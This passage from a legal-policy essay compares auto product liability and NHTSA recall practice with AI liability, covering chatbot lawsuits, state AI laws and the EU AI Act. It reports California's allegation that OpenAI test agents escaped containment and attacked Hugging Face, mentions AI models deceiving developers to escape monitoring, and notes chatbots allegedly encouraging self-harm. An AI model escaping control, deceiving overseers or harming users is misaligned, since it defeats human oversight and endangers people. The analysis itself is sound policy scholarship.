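Courts also needed a way to decide which designs were defective. The test in the commentary to section 402A was whether a product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, but few consumers know what to expect from a steering column at 30 miles per hour. Many courts therefore began to weigh a design's risks against its usefulness and cost. The third Restatement goes further and generally requires the injured person to identify a reasonable alternative design. Suppose a collapsible column would add $10 to the cost of each of 100,000 cars, or $1 million in all. If it would prevent ten cases like the one above, it would save $3 million, and the rigid column is defective. The rigid column might not be defective if the change would prevent only two cases and save $600,000.

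### Choi and Sharkey on software

*Crashworthy Code* (Choi, 2019) applied this doctrine to software that controls machines, such as driverless cars. Because software will eventually fail, Choi would require makers to ensure "safer code crashes" rather than prevent every failure. A court could consider only whether the maker had included enough fault tolerance, without having to find the original error among millions of lines of code. Fault tolerance is a system's ability to stay safe after part of it fails. Suppose the program that recognizes pedestrians freezes. If a simple backup program would have braked and reduced the impact from 30 miles per hour to 10, a maker that left it out would pay for the difference in injury.

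Choi's proposal fits machines because the injuries are physical and engineers can measure what a backup would have prevented. Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend scholarship, published a review of his article that contrasts a laptop that loses a draft with a self-driving lawn mower that runs over someone's foot. The proposal is harder to apply to chatbots. DeHaven could show what a steering column did to a driver's chest, but researchers have no comparable account of how a particular chatbot feature contributes to a suicide.

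In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) argues that product liability can adapt to AI as it did to the mass-produced automobile. She also values lawsuits for the information they produce, since an injured person's lawyers can demand internal documents and question engineers under oath, and regulators can learn from what the lawyers find. In an article on medical AI, Sharkey (2024) wrote that the Food and Drug Administration should rely less on approval before sale and more on monitoring products in use. Until that system exists, she expects product liability to supply some of the information and deterrence.

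That depends on the information becoming public, and defendants can often avoid disclosure by settling. The best-known chatbot case ended in a settlement.

### Garcia and the question of whether AI is a product

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app in which users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. The defendants argued that the app was not a product and that the chatbot's words were protected speech.

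The defendants had some precedent on their side. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court held that product liability does not cover the ideas in a book. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway ruled that Garcia could sue over the app's design, such as the alleged failure to check users' ages, but not over the ideas its characters expressed. Conway also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech, and she allowed most of the claims to go ahead.

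Her ruling is a trial court decision that does not bind other courts, and it made no finding of a defect. The case went no further because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case. ABC 17 News reported that the defendants had also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available.

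In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products. Injured people and attorneys general could sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings, and developers could not use contract terms to escape liability. Unless Congress passes such a law, whether AI systems count as products will depend on each state's courts.

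### The suits against OpenAI

Most of the states suing OpenAI have brought a claim they could win without showing that ChatGPT is a product or that a better design would have prevented a particular death. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that Florida sued in June 2026 and eight more states followed on October 14. The eight allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people plan violence. But they are suing under consumer protection laws, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), and they allege that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing. OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children and keeps improving them. The Associated Press noted that all the allegations may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT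 for teenagers.

California's suit, which ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) covered in November, is closer to Larsen in substance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. It alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the platform for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI has said its own review found nothing close to the July incident.

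California's main allegation is that OpenAI failed to contain its models, testing them in a flawed environment without proper oversight even though it knew they behaved unpredictably. Under Larsen's rule, a court would ask how much of the damage better monitoring would have prevented, for example by stopping the agents in the first hour. But California sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, so the court may never make that calculation.

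Private plaintiffs have to prove that ChatGPT caused their injuries, and often a person's own decision came between the chatbot's response and the injury. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who allege that the chatbot drew up their daughter's schedule for coming off the anti-seizure medication that kept her alive. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

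When the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025, sued OpenAI, the company made an argument much like GM's. It blamed his misuse of ChatGPT, which it said violated its terms of use. The court's reasoning in Larsen could answer this argument, because it held that crashes were foreseeable whether or not the driver was at fault. The comparison is much weaker for one man's decision to shoot strangers, but it is strong for suicide. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 1.2 million people out of 800 million.

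Foreseeability does not settle causation, though. A laboratory can crash the same model of car with a different steering column and measure the difference. OpenAI could replay a conversation on a modified model, but it could not find out what the user would then have done. AI systems are also hard to inspect. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, write that this "black-box" problem has defeated some legal scholars, though they call the difficulties only "seemingly insurmountable." The Eighth Circuit judges were similarly unpersuaded by GM's argument that the extra injury was hard to assess, but their case involved a mechanism that engineers already understood.

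### Negligence, strict liability and damages nobody can pay

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues for negligence, under which a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. General-purpose models can benefit many people who never pay the developer, so developers who had to pay for every harm, however careful they had been, might hold back useful models along with dangerous ones. Larsen supports this position more than Greenman does, because the Larsen court relied on ordinary negligence and declined to rule on strict liability.

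In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, Geistfeld defends strict liability. He objects to the third Restatement's definition of a malfunction as a departure from the maker's design. An airbag that fails to open fits that definition, but an AI model that gives a disastrous answer may not, because it can be running exactly the software its developer released. Geistfeld argues that the Restatement should have kept section 402A's consumer expectations test.

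Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, favors strict liability for a different reason. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that negligence cases focus too narrowly on particular precautions. A court can decide whether a developer skipped a known safety test, but it is less likely to decide that the developer was negligent to train the model at all when nobody knew how to make it safe.

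Weil also addresses disasters too large for any company to pay for, which carmakers facing one crash at a time did not have to consider. Suppose a type of failure causes one $1 trillion catastrophe for every 1,000 accidents costing $10 million each, and the developer could pay at most $100 billion. The threat of a lawsuit would give the developer no reason to account for the other $900 billion of the catastrophe. Weil would recover that amount through punitive damages in the smaller cases, adding $900 million per accident in this example. He would also require developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check the developers' safety practices.

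The calculation depends on how often small accidents foreshadow catastrophes, which nobody knows for AI. The punitive award in this example would also be 90 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that the Constitution will rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation.

An economic model by Chen and colleagues supports part of Weil's approach. In the model, making companies pay more than the actual harm in ordinary cases can discourage them from giving AI products too much autonomy and can leave society better off. But when research can target extreme risks specifically, liability alone does not produce the best result, and regulation can do better.

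### Geier, preemption and Nader's letter to Uber

Congress intended the 1966 Act to work alongside lawsuits. One clause provides that complying with a federal safety standard does not exempt anyone from common-law liability, which judges develop case by case. The judges in Larsen quoted that clause when GM argued that safety design was now a matter for the federal government.

The Supreme Court narrowed the saving clause's effect in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Alexis Geier had hit a tree in a 1987 Honda Accord that had seat belts but no airbag, and she argued that Honda should have fitted one. The Court barred her claim by five votes to four. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that the clause generally preserves lawsuits, but not those that would obstruct a federal purpose. The 1984 compromise on passive restraints had deliberately given manufacturers time and a choice of devices. A legal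 duty to put airbags in every 1987 car would have defeated that plan, so Honda could use the compromise as a defense. The Court limited *Geier* in 2011, when it let a family sue Mazda over a lap-only belt that a federal standard permitted, because preserving the choice of belt was not an important federal aim.

Whether federal law should preempt state AI laws is also disputed. In November 2025, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), 36 state attorneys general opposed a proposal to override state AI laws through a defense bill. Congress left the proposal out of the bill. After *Geier*, a clause preserving lawsuits in a federal AI law would not guarantee that injured people could sue. If the law deliberately gave developers a choice of safeguards, a developer could argue that juries may not penalize it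 for choosing one of them. The AI LEAD Act would instead let states adopt stronger protections.

Nader, aged 92, entered a related dispute in June 2026 by writing an open letter to Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. "Accountability produces safety. Immunity produces casualties," he wrote, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Ralph Nader Warns Uber CEO*. He opposed a California ballot initiative and an amendment to a federal transportation bill, and warned that Uber was seeking to limit its liability while rapidly deploying driverless cars. He gave the example of an Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018.

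The amendment has less to do with driverless cars than the letter suggests. According to *Federal Measure Could Undermine State Rideshare Safety Laws* (Wilson, 2026), it would limit ride-hailing companies' liability for harm caused by their drivers. Larsen concerned a company's responsibility for its own design, and limiting liability for drivers' acts would not obviously affect a claim that an automated driving system was defective.

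Uber's backers withdrew the California initiative that month after a deal with the state's plaintiffs' lawyers. Advocate (2026), a magazine for those lawyers, called the outcome a historic victory, although the resulting law restricts some of the medical charges that crash victims can claim. The federal bill passed a House committee in May 2026 with the amendment attached. It had not become law by November 18, when Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, reported that the committee's likely next chair did not plan to start over.

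## Defect reports and recalls, from Firestone tires to driverless cars

A lawsuit compensates the people who bring it but leaves every other car with the same fault on the road. The 1966 Act addressed those cars by requiring manufacturers to disclose safety defects, and since 1974 they have also had to fix them for free. NHTSA now applies these requirements to driverless cars, so the recall system already regulates one kind of AI.

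### From complaint to remedy

Most recalls begin with the manufacturer, which must report to NHTSA within five working days of deciding that a product has a safety defect. The agency can also open its own investigation in response to owners' complaints, crash reports or a petition from a member of the public.

NHTSA investigators usually open a preliminary evaluation first. On November 13, 2026, the agency opened one into Chicco child seats after five reports that a magnetic chest clip had broken into small pieces. If a problem looks serious, investigators do an engineering analysis to find its cause and extent. The same day, the agency opened an engineering analysis of Honda and Acura engines that shut off at a stop and fail to restart, after 701 complaints.

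If investigators find a defect, they ask the manufacturer for a recall. A manufacturer that refuses can argue its case at a public meeting. NHTSA can then order the recall, and the company can challenge the order in court. Few cases get that far. In a recall, the manufacturer notifies owners and must repair or replace the product free of charge or refund the price.

NHTSA can open a recall query to check whether a recall's remedy worked. Ford recalled Maverick pickups in 2024 because the rear-view camera image could freeze while the truck was reversing, and dealers updated the software. In October 2026 the agency opened a query after five owners reported frozen images in trucks that had received the update.

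The Act barely defines a defect, but in 1975 a federal appeals court read the word broadly in a case about wheels that collapsed on GM pickups. The court held that NHTSA could prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures, without identifying the engineering flaw behind them. GM blamed owners for overloading their trucks with camper bodies, but the court ruled that failures from misuse count if the manufacturer could have foreseen the misuse.

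### Why NHTSA turned from standards to recalls

That ruling made recalls much easier to defend in court than standards. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), the legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued that this difference largely explains why NHTSA wrote few important new standards after the mid-1970s and put its effort into recalls. To defend a standard, the agency had to show in advance that the standard would work. One appeals court rejected the airbag test in 1972. In 1978 another suspended central parts of a truck-brake standard already in force because the antilock brakes that truckmakers used to meet it were unreliable.

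Congress pushed in the same direction. The 1974 law that banned the ignition interlock also required manufacturers to repair defects for free. Mashaw and Harfst saw a cultural preference behind both decisions. American judges and politicians were used to finding a faulty product and making its manufacturer pay, and were less comfortable with officials redesigning every car based on a forecast.

They thought the change had left the public worse off. A standard can improve every new car, while a recall corrects a fault in particular models after people have bought them. Such faults also cause few crashes. NHTSA surveyed crashes from 2005 to 2007 and assigned the critical reason to the vehicle in about 2 percent of them, although the critical reason is only the last failure before a crash.

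### Firestone, GM and the limits of data

In July 1998 Sam Boyden, a researcher at the insurer State Farm, emailed NHTSA about 21 cases in which the tread had peeled off Firestone tires. Many of the tires were on Ford Explorers, which could roll over when the tread came off. NHTSA did not open an investigation until May 2000, after a Houston television station reported on the crashes. Ford had begun replacing the tires in Saudi Arabia in 1999, but US law did not require it to tell NHTSA about replacements abroad. Firestone recalled 14.4 million tires in August 2000, and NHTSA eventually linked the failures to 271 deaths.

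Congress responded that autumn with the TREAD Act, which requires manufacturers to report foreign safety campaigns and regularly send NHTSA "early warning" data, including claims of death or injury and counts of complaints, warranty claims and dealer reports. These reports were meant to let the agency spot defects like Firestone's without an insurer's help.

It missed the defect in GM's ignition switch. In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several related cars, a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the key out of the "run" position. The engine would then stop, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. GM engineers knew by 2005 that the cars could stall this way, but the company treated stalling as an inconvenience to customers.

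In 2007 a NHTSA official proposed investigating why airbags in these cars were failing to inflate, citing 29 complaints, four fatal crashes and 14 field reports. A review panel saw no clear trend and declined to open an investigation. Investigators of a fatal crash in Wisconsin had already noted that the key was out of position. NHTSA admitted in 2015 that its staff had not properly understood how the airbags worked.

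A lawsuit exposed the cause. After Brooke Melton died in a Cobalt in Georgia in 2010, her parents' lawyer hired an engineer who took apart old and new switches. He found that GM had quietly strengthened the part without changing its number, which had made the fault harder to trace. GM began the recall in February 2014 and extended it to 2.6 million cars. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. The case supports Sharkey's argument that lawsuits can produce information regulators lack. It also shows that mandatory reports help only if someone at the agency understands the product well enough to connect them.

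### The crash-reporting order

When software drives the car, a driving mistake can be a vehicle defect. A recall can then correct illegal turns or bad lane changes, which NHTSA could never do for human drivers. This greatly weakens Mashaw and Harfst's complaint that recalls address only a small share of crashes.

Since June 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes under a standing general order. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving at least under stated conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises. The order applies to a crash if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

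A company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to the hospital, sets off an airbag or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle needs towing. Companies must report these systems' less serious crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. Companies that fail to report face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

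The 2025 amendment dropped the one-day deadline for reporting the worst crashes and no longer required companies to report driver-assistance crashes solely because a car needed towing. In *Transportation department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025), Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected to its narrower scope and to the lack of meaningful action against underreporting. The order, issued in April 2025, expires after three years, though NHTSA plans to write it into regulations.

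In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses, citing the burden on companies. It also declined to collect total mileage, because the order is meant to flag possible defects, not to compare companies' safety.

In *The Road to Optimal Safety*, Fodouop (2023) argued that the order wasted an opportunity because it called for written descriptions of crashes, even though the cars record an enormous amount of data, and imposed no safety requirements. He proposed that NHTSA use those recordings to reconstruct and simulate each crash, then update its standards based on the results. This would revive the standard-setting that Mashaw and Harfst thought the courts had discouraged, but the agency would first need far more technical staff.

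### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and extending its stop arm. In autumn 2025, a driverless car from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, drove around one in Georgia while children were getting off. The car hit nobody, so the order did not require Waymo to report the incident. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) traces the investigation, which began that October, to a media report. By contrast, when a Waymo car struck a child near a school in January 2026, the company told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026).

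Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After stopping for a school bus, a car could then drive on because the software classified it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo identified the first known case on September 22, found the fault in October, and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17.

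Waymo filed the recall on December 10, more than three weeks after it had finished the repair. It owned every car, so it had no other owners to notify. A conventional recall can take years and still miss many cars, while this repair reached the whole fleet in 12 days. But the faulty software release had also spread across the fleet within weeks, giving every car that received it the same fault.

Waymo's cars kept illegally passing school buses after the update. Officials in Austin, Texas, asked the company to stop driving at times when children were boarding and leaving buses. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply. Waymo refused because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By mid-January the school district had counted 24 violations, as Ekbatani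 (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause, a remote worker's mistake, which correcting the software's priorities would not have prevented. On January 12 a Waymo stopped for an Austin school bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

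On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query because most of the incidents it had identified came after the software update meant to repair the defect. That justifies an investigation, but it does not show that the update had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the school year continued for more than six months after the update. If there had been 10 incidents in the first period and 15 in the second, most would have come after the update even though the monthly rate had halved. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. But a recall is supposed to remove the defect, and children were still exposed to this one months after Waymo had declared the repair complete.

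Waymo handled a later problem more cautiously. On April 20, 2026, one of its empty cars came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit, and the company found that its software might let a car slow down and then drive into the water. Until it had a permanent fix, Waymo restricted where and in what weather its cars could operate. According to NHTSA (2026), every affected car had received this interim update by the end of that day. A similar restriction during school hours would have given Waymo time to check the bus fix.

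### The Cybercab and the federal rules

Self-certification applies to driverless cars too. On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified that they met every applicable federal standard. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of the technical data behind that certification, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency will examine how far Tesla based its certification on deciding that some standards do not apply to the car.

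The word "applicable" matters because many standards assume a human driver. A rule about a foot-operated brake might mean that every car must have a pedal, or it might not apply to a car without one. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, whose vehicles also lack manual controls, asked NHTSA in 2025 for an exemption from parts of eight standards so that it could charge for rides. It was still waiting in mid-2026, according to a review by the law firm Covington (2026). Self-certification let Tesla start service without waiting for NHTSA to answer, though the agency could later reject Tesla's reading of the rules.

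NHTSA is amending the standards to remove this uncertainty. Its 2026 proposals would exempt cars without manual controls from rules on gear displays, windshield wipers and defrosters, and would drop the requirement for a hand- or foot-operated brake control. The cars would still have to stop within the same distance. But whether the software brakes at the right moment is "an independent question," according to the agency, and none of the amendments would set a test of driving ability.

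In June 2026 NHTSA also withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary oversight program for automated vehicles proposed in the last days of the Biden administration. Industry comments suggested that few companies would join, and safety groups thought a voluntary program was too weak. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which Covington listed among the bills still before Congress, would direct NHTSA to write safety regulations for automated driving and let companies remove manual controls. For now, NHTSA regulates how automated vehicles drive mainly by investigating defects after they appear.

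### The cost of delay

In the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer argue that the United States has been too slow to deploy driverless cars. They point out that more than 278,000 people died on US roads from 2018 to 2024, after Congress failed to pass two bills that would have created a national framework for driverless cars. They accept that the bills would not have prevented all those deaths, but believe earlier deployment would have saved many lives. They draw the same lesson for AI and want Congress to stop states from regulating the development of leading models.

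Waymo's crash record is their best evidence. In a 2025 study, company researchers compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver to estimated crash rates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Serious crashes were so rare that the 95 percent confidence interval for the 85 percent figure ran from 39 to 99 percent, but even a 39 percent reduction would be a large improvement.

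The record is weaker evidence about deaths. If human drivers have 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 270 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 percent confidence that it does better, because e^(−1.1 × 2.7) is about 0.05. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025. Its researchers also had to adjust the human figures for crashes that people never report. The record also covers only Waymo. In May 2026 NHTSA began investigating another developer, Avride, after crashes in Texas that raised doubts about its cars' ability to change lanes and respond to obstacles.

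The number of lives lost to delay is also far smaller than 278,000. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year. If driverless cars had covered 1 percent of that and prevented 80 percent of the deaths, they would have saved about 290 people a year at the 2025 death rate. Reaching even that share would have required an enormous fleet, and Waymo did not open its driverless service to the general public until October 2020. Waymo was also able to operate without a federal framework. Frazier and Thierer are right that delay does harm, and the harm will grow as these fleets do, but they do not show that the 2017 bills would have saved many lives by 2024.

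Michael Brooks is executive director of the Center for Auto Safety, which Nader helped found in 1970. Brooks (2026) told a House subcommittee that the draft SELF DRIVE Act would take power from the states without replacing it with federal safety standards. Under the bill, companies would write a "safety case," a document arguing that their vehicles were safe, but would not have to submit it unless the government demanded it. He compared this to a quiz that manufacturers write and grade themselves. He also warned that the bill would weaken victims' right to sue and leave them to rely on slow federal defect investigations.

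Experience supports Brooks on the value of state powers. In October 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, GM's driverless taxi company, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. NHTSA issues no such permits, and in the school bus case it could only ask Waymo whether it would stop driving at school times. Brooks is less convincing when he treats all driverless cars as unproven, since Waymo's injury record is now strong.

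### AI laws that require reports

Crawford praised the gradual deployment of self-driving cars as a model for AI, but the main US state laws on advanced AI do not let regulators order a recall. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

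California's reporting duty is broader than NHTSA's order in one respect. A developer may have to report that a model deceived it to escape monitoring, even if nobody was hurt, provided the incident shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But the public will see only anonymized summaries of the reports, whereas NHTSA publishes individual crash reports with some details removed.

SB 53 lets the attorney general seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not authorize an agency to set minimum performance standards for models or order a developer to withdraw a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an oversight office without either power. An earlier version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omitted that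 ban. Officials in either state who learned of a dangerous model would have to persuade the developer to act or find authority in another law, as California did when it sued OpenAI.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, and since August 2026 it has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models and require developers to reduce serious risks. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have the developer withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

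How well a recall would work depends on who holds the model. A developer that runs a model on its own computers could change or withdraw it everywhere at once, as Waymo did with its software, but one that has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, cannot retrieve the copies others have downloaded.
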